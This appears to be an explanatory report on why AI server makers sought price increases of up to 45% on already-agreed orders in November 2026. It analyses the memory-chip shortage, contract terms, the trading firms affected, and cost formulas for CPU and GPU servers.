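# Price increases on AI servers after contracts were signed, November 2026

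## How AI servers are sold and why memory became expensive

An AI server is a computer for training or running artificial intelligence models. It sits in a rack in a data center, usually with hundreds or thousands of identical machines. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Supermicro assemble these servers from other firms' parts and sell them under their own names. Large buyers order months before delivery. In November 2026, press reports said all four companies were asking customers to pay more, in some cases 45% more, for orders that both sides had already agreed on, a practice called repricing. The main reason was the price of memory chips, which had risen severalfold in little more than a year. Whether a buyer has to pay the increase depends on the contract, the law and how badly the buyer needs the servers.

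### The parts and who makes them

The most expensive parts of most AI servers are the graphics processors (GPUs), which do the many parallel calculations behind an AI model. Nvidia supplies most of them. Ordinary processors (CPUs), mainly from Intel and AMD, run the operating system and keep the GPUs supplied with data. The CPUs need working memory, or DRAM, which comes on plug-in modules called RDIMMs. The current generation of ordinary DRAM is DDR5. Solid-state drives, which use another kind of chip called NAND flash, keep data when the power is off. The server also has network cards, power supplies and cooling. In a server without GPUs, called a CPU node, memory makes up a much larger share of the cost.

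Each AI GPU also has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips mounted next to the processor so that data can move between the two very fast. The GPU maker buys the HBM and sells it as part of the GPU. A server maker therefore pays for memory directly when it buys modules and indirectly through the price of the GPU.

Three companies make nearly all DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of worldwide DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce published on December 1 in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). The server makers are assemblers between the component suppliers and the customers. They compete with contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which build servers to order for the largest data center operators, known as hyperscalers.

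### From quote to payment

Unlike a laptop, a large server order generally has no list price, because every buyer wants a different mix of processors, memory, storage and network equipment. 刘 (2026), in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that a buyer usually makes an inquiry, gets a quote for the project, and then signs a contract or places an order. The rules on price may be in the quote, in special terms or in a master purchase agreement covering many orders, and one has to read these documents together.

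The seller first quotes a price that is valid for a limited period, commonly 30 days but sometimes only 14 during the shortage. After that, the seller can issue a new quote based on what parts cost at the time.

If the buyer likes the quote, it sends a purchase order. The two sides can agree on a fixed price, or on an indicative price, which is an estimate they later replace with a final figure. They can also agree on a price with a repricing clause, which lets the seller raise it before shipment. In all three cases the document shows a dollar amount, which is one reason a buyer's finance department may believe a price is settled when it isn't.

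Next the seller accepts the order, which in ordinary commerce completes the contract. If the contract includes price protection (a promise not to change the price between order and shipment), the price is then final, as most people would expect, but a repricing clause leaves it open to change.

The buyer then waits for delivery. The Next Web's *Intel and AMD lock Chinese data centres into multi-year CPU deals* reports delivery times of 40 weeks or more for some server components and around six months for some of Intel's Xeon server processors. During the wait, the order is part of the server maker's backlog, the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered. The maker has to obtain the parts in these months, and if it didn't buy them on the day of the order, it pays the price on the day it does. Shipment normally ends the period in which a repricing clause applies.

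Lenovo's chief financial officer told 刘 that some customers who once asked for 30 days' credit now pay the full amount in advance to secure servers. Lenovo still gives large internet companies credit. It asks some neoclouds, newer companies that buy GPU servers and rent them out, to prepay, or it keeps ownership of the GPUs until they pay. In some projects, an outside lender finances the neocloud, which then pays Lenovo. Prepayment gives the server maker cash to buy parts, but it doesn't fix the price unless the contract includes a term that does.

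### Why memory ran short

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, projects that the major cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. These figures overstate the growth in equipment because part of the increase comes from higher memory prices. TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) projects a smaller rise, of nearly 31%, in the number of AI servers shipped in 2026.

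The industry was less prepared for a second source of demand, AI agents. These programs carry out long tasks by running code and calling other software, and they do much of their work on CPUs. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) names general-purpose servers with ordinary memory modules as the main memory platform for this work. According to figures from Counterpoint Research in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), AI data centers used to have four GPUs for each CPU and now have two, and the ratio is moving towards one to one. The memory attached to each CPU is also growing. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes per CPU socket, nearly three times as much as the previous generation.

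Memory makers had meanwhile moved production to HBM. HBM and DDR5 are both types of DRAM made from silicon wafers in the same factories, and TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) already described them as competing for the same capacity. According to the investor Tunguz, a gigabyte of HBM needs roughly three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of DDR5. A factory that makes one more gigabyte of HBM therefore makes about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory.

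The makers accepted that because HBM earned more per wafer. In the second quarter of 2025, the HBM then on sale sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, according to TrendForce. Since it took three times the wafers, each wafer of HBM brought in at least a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. A year later, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found HBM selling near the price of conventional DRAM while still costing about three times as much to make. On those numbers, a wafer of HBM earned only about a third of what it would have earned as conventional DRAM.

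TrendForce foresaw some switching back from HBM to DDR5, but its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), from July, still describes HBM as taking a growing share of wafer capacity and squeezing the supply of server modules. The makers seem to be counting on higher HBM contract prices, which TrendForce thinks could rise by 70–140% in 2027. Whichever product the makers favor, buyers of plain DDR5 modules compete indirectly with Nvidia for the same wafers.

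Suppliers also shifted ordinary DRAM output from PCs, phones and TVs to servers, where profits were higher. EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, a TrendForce release, describes makers cutting deliveries to PC companies even though demand for PCs was weakening. The shift helped server buyers somewhat, but it couldn't add capacity.

Building a memory factory and bringing it to full production often takes three to five years, according to the consulting firm Deloitte, which doesn't expect supply from current investment before 2029 or 2030. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start in 2028, 凤凰网科技 reports. TrendForce expects some output from new plants in the second half of 2027, which is still too late for servers due early that year. The dates differ partly because a plant can ship its first chips long before it runs at full volume.

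### The course of prices

Large buyers negotiate a contract price with memory makers, usually for a quarter at a time. Small lots sell on the open market at a daily spot price, which moves sooner and further than the contract price. The contract price matters more to server makers, and TrendForce has the most regular series of contract prices.

Memory prices began rising in the second half of 2025. In late October, TrendForce raised its forecast of the fourth-quarter price increase for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) from 8–13% to 18–23%. That was still far below TrendForce's later figure of 45–50%, reported in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. For server memory alone, TrendForce's *Server DRAM Price Surge* gives 43–48%. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) then raised the next quarter's forecast for conventional DRAM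 from 55–60% to 90–95%. It forecast an increase of about 90% for server DRAM, the largest quarterly rise on record. Increases later slowed to 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), and to 10–15% in the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

The third column of the table gives the price level, calculated from the midpoints with the mid-2025 price set at 100. Most of the quarterly figures are estimates TrendForce made during or shortly before the quarter, and the figures for two quarters cover all conventional DRAM, so the price levels are approximate.

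| Quarter | Contract price against the quarter before | Level (mid-2025 = 100) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q 2025 | about +13%, server DRAM (derived from the half-year total) | 113 | TrendForce |
| 4Q 2025 | +43–48%, server DRAM | 164 | TrendForce |
| 1Q 2026 | about +90%, server DRAM | 312 | TrendForce |
| 2Q 2026 | +58–63%, conventional DRAM | 500 | EMSNow |
| 3Q 2026 | +13–18%, server DRAM | 578 | TrendForce |
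| 4Q 2026 | +10–15%, conventional DRAM | 650 | Evertiq |

TrendForce's own totals are a little lower. In August it put the rise in server DRAM prices at 64% for the second half of 2025 and about 270% for the whole of 2026, which together make server memory at the end of 2026 roughly six times as expensive as in the middle of 2025. The contract price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose similarly, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, which cites Fortune.

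A price that rises 400% is five times the old price, because the increase is added to the original amount. The 400% figure circulates in connection with the server makers because JPMorgan's research department used it. As 刘 reports, the bank predicted in August 2026 that DRAM prices would rise by more than 400% in total from the beginning of 2024 to the end of 2026. This three-year forecast does not show how much memory prices rose between the signing and delivery of any particular order, which requires the quarterly figures.

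People also mistake revenue growth for price increases. Counterpoint reported that worldwide DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year before, and that shipments rose by only about 4%. These growth figures are often quoted together, but they cover different periods. *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 钛媒体, makes clear that the 4% is growth over the previous quarter. TrendForce put DRAM revenue growth over that same quarter at 24.5%, according to 박. With 4% more memory sold, the average price must have risen by about 20% in three months, though this is rough because the two firms count slightly differently. Higher prices explain most of the revenue growth on either comparison, but the 369% covers the whole industry's sales, including memory for phones and HBM, so a server maker's memory bill need not have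 risen by the same percentage.

### Selling at one price and buying at another

Suppose a server maker accepted an order at the end of December 2025 and budgeted $10,000 for the memory in each machine. If it bought that memory at contract prices in the second quarter of 2026, after increases of about 90% and then about 60%, it paid roughly $30,000. The maker absorbs the extra $20,000 if the contract fixes the server's price, but it can raise the customer's price if the contract has a repricing clause. A fixed price would also have let the maker keep the savings if memory had become cheaper, which weakens sellers' argument that fixed prices are an unreasonable burden.

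The obvious remedy is for the seller to buy the memory on the day it sells the server, but that takes a lot of cash. Lenovo's finance chief told 刘 that the company has to put more working capital into buying parts early. He said customers would willingly wait two years, but Lenovo is unlikely to sign two-year contracts because it has to protect its cash flow.

Matching memory purchases to server sales also requires a supplier who is willing to sell. In the autumn of 2025, several large memory suppliers were reportedly declining to quote prices for October. Tom's Hardware's *Server DRAM prices surge up to 50%*, drawing on the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, reported that big American and Chinese cloud companies received only about 70% of the server memory they ordered, even after accepting price increases of up to 50%. Smaller server makers and distributors received 35–40% of their orders. A firm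 that receives so little of its order can't match its purchases to its sales, even if it has the money.

Many long-term supply agreements don't protect buyers from price increases because they fix the quantity but not the price. A server maker with such an agreement knows how many machines it can build next year but not what they will cost. Processors are the clearest example. In mid-2026 Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that Intel and AMD were signing extended agreements with Chinese data center buyers. According to Quartz's summary of the report, the buyers commit to specific volumes without a fixed price, mostly for about twelve months, though some talks involve two years or more. The buyers accepted these terms because they thought going without processors would be worse than paying more. At the time, prices for some server processors in China were rising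 by more than 10% a month, and certain lines cost over 40% more than in January.

Memory agreements are more mixed. Several American cloud companies have signed multi-year contracts that restrict how far suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce, and some agreements from the second quarter of 2026 onwards include price ceilings. 박 reports that by December such ceilings covered about half of all DRAM purchases by volume. A ceiling protects buyers less than a fixed price does, since the price can still rise to the ceiling. TrendForce expected that from the third quarter of 2026 the increases would fall mainly on customers without long-term agreements and on extra volume bought outside those agreements.

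Server makers have tried to get the same sort of protection. TrendForce found that in January 2026 they were negotiating annual memory agreements alongside the cloud companies, amid what it called "intense competition among buyers". A maker that secured a price ceiling on most of its memory has a much weaker claim that it had no choice but to reprice than one that bought quarter by quarter.

### Supply in 2027

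The research firms expect the shortage to last through 2027 but prices to rise more slowly. In July TrendForce estimated that the supply of server memory modules, measured in bits, would grow by 15–20% in 2027, much less than the growth in server processors. That gave even buyers with enough memory for 2026 a reason to stock up, which makes the shortage worse.

By November there were faint signs of relief. Some Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for server DRAM outside long-term agreements, but 권's *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026) reports, using TrendForce's figures, that North American companies quickly took the freed volume. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That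 compounds to a rise of between 8% and 31% over the year. In the central scenario of GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), the first broad fall in contract prices comes in the first quarter of 2028. TrendForce's forecasts were far too low in late 2025 and again in early 2026, so these ranges are probably too narrow, and an error could now go in either direction.

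The memory makers are more definite. Samsung expects the shortage to continue through 2028. SK Hynix told investors in October that it has in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM output through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation, and that long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports both statements. These companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism, though signed contracts are stronger evidence than forecasts.

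Server makers, which have to buy the memory, expect much the same. HPE expects memory and storage prices to be high throughout 2027, and Lenovo's chairman told 刘 that supply, rather than demand, now limits the company's AI server business. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said on November 24 that the gap between demand and supply would probably be wider in 2027 than in 2026 (杨, 2026, *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元*). By then Dell had accepted $132.3 billion of AI server orders that it had yet to deliver.

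## The November 2026 reports: trading firms asked to pay up to 45% more

The Financial Times broke the story on Sunday, November 22, 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary that evening, *Производители ИИ-серверов начали повышать цены по уже подписанным контрактам* (2026), Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were asking customers for extra money at delivery. The demands covered AI servers, memory modules and network equipment, and some came months after the two sides had signed contracts that stated a price. Some increases were 45%. The makers blamed the cost of DRAM and a worldwide shortage of printed circuit boards, which forecasters expect to last until 2028.

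The buyers the newspaper named, Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading, are trading firms rather than AI companies. They trade securities with their own money, mostly by computer. Much of this is market making, in which a firm offers both to buy and to sell the same security and earns the small difference between the two prices. All three are building large data centers. Trading firms have mostly accepted the higher charges. The known exception is XTX Markets, a British competitor, which sued Dell in Ireland in June.

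Most of the later articles repeat this one report, so they add little evidence. Ferreira (2026) covered it for Tom's Hardware on November 23 in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*. For Yicai, 刘 interviewed Lenovo executives and read the makers' published sales terms, but took the 25–45% range from reports that the article doesn't name.

### Who gave which figure

The Financial Times relied largely on people it did not name. HPE and Supermicro declined to comment, and Dell and Lenovo did not answer repeated requests, according to Faisal's *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices* (2026). The three trading firms also declined or did not reply, according to HardverFokusz's *Drasztikus áremelés az AI-szerverek piacán* (2026). None of them has therefore confirmed that it paid a surcharge, or how much.

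Headlines have run several of the report's figures together, though they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 30% and up to 45% | Gap between the agreed price of an order and the amount due at delivery | Unnamed; accounts differ on whether it was one person or several |
| At least 20–30% | Rise in the price of GPU servers | One unnamed person familiar with the market |
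| Three times the earlier price, or more | Price of CPU nodes | The same person |

Only the top row is about repricing. PC Format's *Producenci serwerów żądają nawet o 45% wyższych cen po wcześniejszym uzgodnieniu stawek* (2026) attributes its three percentages to a single source, Kommersant to experts the Financial Times interviewed, and HardverFokusz to industry sources. Kommersant's "25%, 30% or 45%" reads like a few remembered examples, with no average or number of orders for each increase. The headline of Amir's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* (2026) omits "up to" and has the makers raising prices "by 45%", which presents the highest reported case as the usual one. The best-documented increase, Dell's demand on XTX, is much smaller, at about 11–13% of the contract by 刘's calculation.

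The other two rows describe market prices, and neither Faisal nor HardverFokusz gives the period over which those prices rose. An order could still cost over 40% more even if no GPU server in it rose by that much. For example, if GPU servers make up 90% of an order's value and rise in price by 25%, and CPU nodes make up the remaining 10% and triple in price, the whole order costs 42.5% more. Whether the repriced orders had such a mix is unknown.

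Faisal mentions reports from earlier in the shortage that Dell and Lenovo had been preparing increases of up to 15% on servers and PCs, and that Nvidia planned to raise AI server prices by more than 15%. These figures could be confused with the November ones, but they appear to be general price increases, which a buyer learns about before ordering.

In May, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said the company was in effect repricing systems "every day", according to an article carried by Interactive Brokers. His comment makes the Financial Times report more believable, but he was describing prices in general and did not say that Dell was adding 25–45% to orders it had accepted. The evidence for increases of that size still comes from a small number of unnamed people.

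### "The compute is valuable"

According to Ferreira's headline, financial firms still pay because "the compute is valuable" ("compute" means computing capacity). The quote came from one unnamed person, though the headline reads as if the firms said it or share the view. Kommersant attributes it to the same source who said that buyers now sign at an indicative price and that, in the English version Faisal quotes, "the price could be arbitrarily high by the time they deliver it". This person added that "we" had never turned down a delivery over the price. The "we" suggests someone on the buying side but doesn't identify the firm, and the remark is evidence only about that one buyer.

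The remark about indicative prices matters more than the one about value because it affects whether the makers did anything wrong. A maker that charges more at delivery may be breaking a fixed-price contract, whereas a contract with an indicative price may allow the increase. Faisal writes at the start of the article that buyers had signed fixed-price orders, but later that it remains unclear whether the original contracts permitted the changes. The later statement is safer. The repriced orders may well include both types, since the source called indicative prices the standard "now", which implies that buyers used to get firmer prices.

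Other accounts suggest that the practice had spread by then. PC Format reports that customers sign knowing they will probably pay much more at delivery. *Dell's AI server demand surges as customers accept uncertain pricing* (Nadig, 2026) reports that as early as May, many of Dell's largest customers were signing multi-year contracts for AI servers without guaranteed prices. PC Format also includes hyperscalers among the buyers facing unexpected increases, but that may be a misreading, because Kommersant and Faisal name only trading firms as affected buyers.

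### What trading firms do with the servers

Trading firms use much of this computing to train models that predict prices. Jane Street and Hudson River Trading build their own models in their own data centers, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. One of Hudson River Trading's data centers is inside a Norwegian mountain, where water from a fjord cools the GPUs. More accurate models usually take longer to make a prediction, and a late prediction may be worthless, so the firms try to balance accuracy and speed. They hope that larger models will let them predict prices further ahead.

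Jane Street's *Street View* describes a Texas data center that the firm refitted for liquid cooling and uses for research and trading. It holds 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks. Miller (2026), in *Jane Street's AI Evolution*, reports that the firm started with six Dell servers and now has its teams bid for GPU time in an internal auction. The auction suggests that Jane Street's researchers would find a use for more GPUs soon after they arrived, but it doesn't prove a severe shortage, because an auction is a sensible way to share any expensive resource.

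Most of this work is research. Ioana Boier, who heads capital markets strategy at Nvidia, said in Lambda's announcement of a deal with Hudson River Trading that quantitative trading needs a lot of computing to train models and run large simulations. In Optiver's *Accelerated computing in trading, powered by NVIDIA*, Boier argues that firms are really trying to save "the researcher time". Nvidia sells the GPUs, so Boier has a commercial interest in saying this, but the point is plausible. If a delivery is late, highly paid researchers run fewer experiments and wait longer for the results.

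A late delivery doesn't stop a firm from trading, because its existing models keep running on its existing machines. The firm loses the improvements it would have made in the meantime, and may fall behind competitors whose servers arrived on time. This loss could be very large, but it is hard to measure, and a firm that has just agreed to pay a surcharge may be inclined to overestimate it. The cost of an empty data center is easier to see, because the owner has already paid for a building, power connection and cooling that are useless without servers.

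### How few other sellers there are

A dissatisfied buyer has fewer real alternatives than the number of server makers suggests. No single maker dominates the world server market. Dell has about 10% and Supermicro just over 9%, followed by the Chinese maker IEIT Systems, Lenovo and HPE, according to Computer Weekly's *SuperMicro takes on server leaders as AMD pushes on-premise AI*. The Financial Times named four of these five companies as raising prices on agreed orders, and all of them depend on the same three memory makers.

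A buyer that switches also has to place a new order, which the new maker will quote at today's memory costs, so the buyer pays for the increase anyway and goes to the back of another queue. It may not be an important customer there, either. Supply Chain Dive reported that Dell was putting large strategic customers first while memory was short, and that HPE was trying to secure supply through long-term agreements.

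Faye (2026) reports in *AI supply chain strain means Dell wants buyers planning earlier* that by September Dell was telling investors that cooling, networking and power components for whole racks were in short supply, as well as memory. David Schmoock, who runs Dell's global revenue operations, told Faye's outlet that buyers who plan early with the company can avoid delays of up to 120 days. He cited high-frequency traders as an example of customers for whom the technology is the product.

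Renting is the most realistic alternative to buying, and the trading firms already do a lot of it. In August, CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) announced a multi-year agreement worth several billion dollars, and Blockworks puts Jane Street's purchases from CoreWeave at $6 billion. These contracts give the firms some protection against a late server delivery. They also show what the firms are willing to pay for computing, so we can compare a surcharge with a delay.

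### A hypothetical: a 30% surcharge or a six-month wait

Suppose a trading firm has agreed to pay $35 million for enough GPU servers to fill a one-megawatt data center. (The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can supply.) *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. The $35 million price is 70% of that, assuming the other 30% goes to the building, power and cooling.

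Just before delivery, the maker asks for 30% more, or $10.5 million. The firm can pay and receive the servers now, or refuse and wait six months. Mo and Baptista reported waits of that length for some Intel server processors.

If the firm refuses and orders from another maker at today's prices, it still pays about $45.5 million and has no servers for half a year. Refusing makes financial sense only if the firm can get the old price by waiting, perhaps because the maker gives in or memory becomes cheaper. The firm then saves $10.5 million but goes without the servers for six months.

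The value of those six months depends on how one values a year's use of a megawatt. The rental prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected vary greatly with contract length.

| Rental contract | Price per megawatt per year | Value of six months | Result of waiting for the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million | $20 million | Firm loses $9.5 million |
| Three years | a little over $20 million | a little over $10 million | Roughly even |
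| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million | $4.9–9.4 million | Firm gains about $1–6 million |

The break-even point is $21 million per megawatt per year. With a 45% surcharge it would be $31.5 million, still below the short-term rental price. Even the highest surcharge in the reports is therefore worth paying for a firm that would otherwise have to rent GPUs for a few months at short notice. A firm that can plan years ahead might do better to wait, provided it does get the old price.

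The table probably makes waiting look somewhat worse than it is. Rental prices include electricity and staff, which an empty data center barely needs. Servers that arrive six months late can also stay in use six months longer, although newer machines will have made them less valuable by then. Two smaller effects nearly cancel out. Leaving a $15 million building unused for six months costs about $0.5 million if its cost is spread over 15 years, while a firm that pays on delivery earns about $0.9 million by keeping $35 million at 5% interest for those six months. Waiting could instead be worse than the table shows if a trading firm makes far more from a megawatt of computing than a cloud company charges for it, which may be the case, but trading firms don't publish that figure.

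TrendForce expects memory contract prices to keep rising in 2027, though more slowly, which weakens the case for waiting. A buyer who turns down a surcharge in November 2026 hoping to get the old price later is more likely to face a higher price in the spring than a lower one.

### Whether the buyers have a choice

The server makers describe their customers much as the unnamed buyer does. Briefly's *hpe tweaks tcs so it can change quotes as ram prices rise* reproduces HPE's remark about how its customers reacted to price increases: "it was all about speed to get the product, not the price". That view suits a seller and may be true, but it doesn't explain why sellers can now ask for more money after agreeing on a price.

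Trading firms presumably valued computing before the shortage too, but Faye recalls that buyers could then hold out for a discount at the end of the quarter, because the maker wanted the sale and a competitor could supply similar machines. The value of the servers sets the most a buyer would pay. Competition normally keeps the price well below that, but the shortage has removed much of the competition. Faisal writes that buyers who don't pay the increase risk losing the hardware altogether. If that is accurate, the threat works because the compute is valuable, and makers are able to make it because buyers lack other sellers.

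The trading firms still have options, since they have money and lawyers and can rent computing capacity. Only XTX is known to have sued. The others may have felt they had no choice, but their contracts may also have allowed the increase. Some may have negotiated the surcharge down in private, and others may have decided that a lawsuit wasn't worth a quarrel with a company from which they'll need more servers next year. Lack of choice seems to be a matter of degree, and it hurts a firm most when it has a fixed-price contract, an empty data center and no rented capacity to fall back on.

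Buyers with less money have reacted differently. HPE said that some customers might accept a less powerful configuration to get a server at all, and Nadig reports that some of Dell's customers had begun to delay purchases in the hope that prices would settle. A report about firms that paid the surcharge can't show how many others bought less or gave up.

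## Why CPU nodes tripled in price while GPU servers rose far less

The unnamed source who said GPU servers had become at least 20–30% more expensive also said that CPU nodes now cost at least three times as much. Both use memory modules from the same three manufacturers, but CPU nodes rose more mostly because memory made up a larger share of their original price.

### The price formula

Call the old price of a server 1. Let s be the share of that price that paid for memory, so that everything else, including the seller's margin, makes up 1 − s. Let m be the new price of memory divided by the old one, so m = 2 if memory has doubled. If nothing else changes, the memory in the server now costs sm, and

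new price ÷ old price = (1 − s) + sm = 1 + s(m − 1)

Suppose memory has become five times as expensive. If memory made up half the price of a CPU node, the node now costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 times as much. If it made up one-sixteenth of the price of a GPU server, about 6%, the server costs 1 + 0.0625 × 4 = 1.25 times as much. The same rise in memory prices can therefore produce both reported increases, though these shares are round numbers that happen to fit them.

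### Two real machines

*AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, 2023) estimates what the parts of two typical servers cost. The CPU server had two processors and one terabyte of memory, and cost a large buyer about $10,424, including roughly $700 for the server maker's margin. Memory made up nearly 40% of that price and flash storage 14.7%. The GPU server, Nvidia's DGX H100, had twice as much ordinary memory, not counting the HBM inside the GPUs, but sold for around $270,000, so ordinary memory was less than 5% of the price.

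These shares are from 2023, but they still held when the shortage began. A terabyte is sixteen 64-gigabyte modules, so nearly 40% of $10,424 is about $260 per module. The contract price of such a module was $255 in the third quarter of 2025 and $450 in the fourth, according to Counterpoint figures in TahawulTech. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported $927 for the first quarter of 2026 and expected up to about $1,500 in the third. At $1,500, m is about 5.9 over the year. Retail prices rose about as much over a longer period. In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) found a third-party seller asking $23,811 for 512 gigabytes of server-type memory that had cost $4,200.

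Sixteen memory modules at $255 each cost $4,080, or 39% of the CPU server's price. When modules cost 5.9 times as much (m = 5.9), the server costs 2.9 times as much, about $30,300. The DGX H100 needs 32 modules, but at $255 each they make up only 3% of its price, so the same increase makes it 15% more expensive. If modules make up the full 5% of its price instead, it becomes 24% more expensive.

A CPU node with more memory does triple in cost. Dell's PowerEdge R7725 has two processors and 24 memory slots, and filling them with 64-gigabyte modules would have cost $6,120 in the third quarter of 2025. *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026) gives a similar figure of $6,000–6,500 for the memory in a standard server in early 2025, when memory was 45–48% of the cost of the server's parts. With memory at that share, the total cost of the parts rises to 3.2 or 3.3 times the old level.

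Not every CPU server has tripled in price, though. AMD's *Managing the Server Memory Market Challenge of 2026* (2026) mentions a configuration that went from about $25,000 to $35,000–40,000 in nine months. With m = 3.3, roughly the rise in module prices over that time, the memory share would have been 17–26%. AMD sells server processors and is urging customers not to postpone purchases, so it has a reason to choose a mild example. But the tripling figure comes from one person and seems to apply to machines with a lot of memory.

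### A share of cost is not a share of price

HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, told investors in March 2026 that DRAM and flash together made up more than half of the materials cost of a traditional server, according to The Next Platform's *HPE Works Harder And Smarter To Chase Datacenter Profits*. Putting that half into the formula with m = 5 to get a tripled price would be wrong for two reasons.

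One is that materials cost leaves out the seller's margin and other expenses. If materials are 80% of a server's price and memory is half of the materials, memory is 40% of the price. With m = 5 the price then rises to 2.6 times the old one if the maker adds only its extra cost, and to 3 times if materials stay at 80% of the price. (Whether the makers have charged more than their added cost is a separate matter.)

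The gap between memory's share of component costs and its share of the price is much larger for GPUs, because most of what a buyer pays for a GPU is Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Using 63% as memory's share of the price, with m = 5, would overstate the increase, giving GPUs that cost 3.5 times as much. Patel and Wong put Nvidia's gross profit on the $270,000 DGX H100 at almost $190,000, and a rise in memory costs doesn't automatically increase that profit. For Dell or HPE, though, Nvidia's whole price is a cost.

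The other mistake is to count the same price rise twice. Memory made up such a high share of server costs because it had already become several times more expensive by March. Bajarin put its share at 65–70% of a standard server's materials in February, and SHI's *Memory now accounts for 59% of server costs* reports a Gartner figure of 59% from May. One can combine these shares only with later price increases.

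### From signing to delivery

For a surcharge, m must also be measured from the signing of the order to the maker's purchase of the memory, which happens at or before delivery. JPMorgan's 400% figure starts in 2024, so the price of an order signed in early 2026 already included most of that rise.

The table applies the Counterpoint module prices to Patel and Wong's two machines, with all other parts unchanged. It assumes the maker buys the memory in the third quarter of 2026 at $1,500 a module.

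| Order signed | Module price then | m | CPU node: memory share | CPU node: rise in cost | GPU server: memory share | GPU server: rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q 2025 | $255 | 5.9 | 39% | 191% | 3% | 15% |
| 4Q 2025 | $450 | 3.3 | 53% | 124% | 5% | 12% |
| 1Q 2026 | $927 | 1.6 | 70% | 43% | 10% | 6% |

A later order has a higher memory share but a lower m, and the lower m matters more. The 70% in the last row is at the top of the published estimates, perhaps because makers were still using memory they had bought at lower prices. If the share were 50%, the rise would be 31%.

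A 45% surcharge is therefore roughly what buyers would expect on CPU nodes ordered early in 2026 and delivered two quarters later, but it is much harder to explain on an order made up only of GPU servers. If ordinary memory was 5% of the price at signing, its price would have to rise tenfold before delivery to account for the surcharge. Some makers may have had to buy memory on the spot market. GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026) gives a February spot price of $2,200–2,500 for a 64-gigabyte module, against a contract price of $820–950. Even at that spot price, a DGX H100 ordered in the third quarter of 2025 would have cost only about 25% more. A 45% surcharge on such a machine must include other costs or extra margin.

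Memory alone could account for the increase Dell sought on XTX's order. By 刘's figures, XTX agreed to pay about $327,000 for each of 1,680 GPU servers, and Dell then asked for $37,000–42,000 more per server. If each server had 32 memory modules, and each module rose from $255 to $1,500, the increase would be about $40,000. This match is weak evidence because the amount of memory in the servers is unknown.

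### Flash, processors and circuit boards

Ferreira blames the RAM shortage for the tripled cost of CPU nodes. Other parts have also become more expensive, flash storage most of all. Flash prices rose 80–90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90 From Q4 2025* (2026), and TrendForce projected another 70–75% for the second in a release on I-Connect007. For the third quarter, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that server drives would probably rise by more than 30%. Together, these increases would make flash about four times as expensive as in late 2025. Evertiq gives a forecast of a further 15–20% rise in the fourth quarter.

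Processor prices rose much less. Kundu's *CPU prices jump 20% since March* reports that server processors became 10–20% more expensive in the weeks after March 2026. AMD was reportedly planning two increases that would total about 16–17%. The server makers also blame circuit board prices, but the reports give no percentage for them.

In Patel and Wong's CPU server, everything except memory and flash made up 46% of the price. If all of it rose by 20%, the effects on an order from the third quarter of 2025 would be roughly these:

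| Part | Share of old price | Assumed change | Added to the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 39% | 5.9 times | 191% |
| Flash storage | 15% | 4 times | 44% |
| Everything else | 46% | 20% more | 9% |

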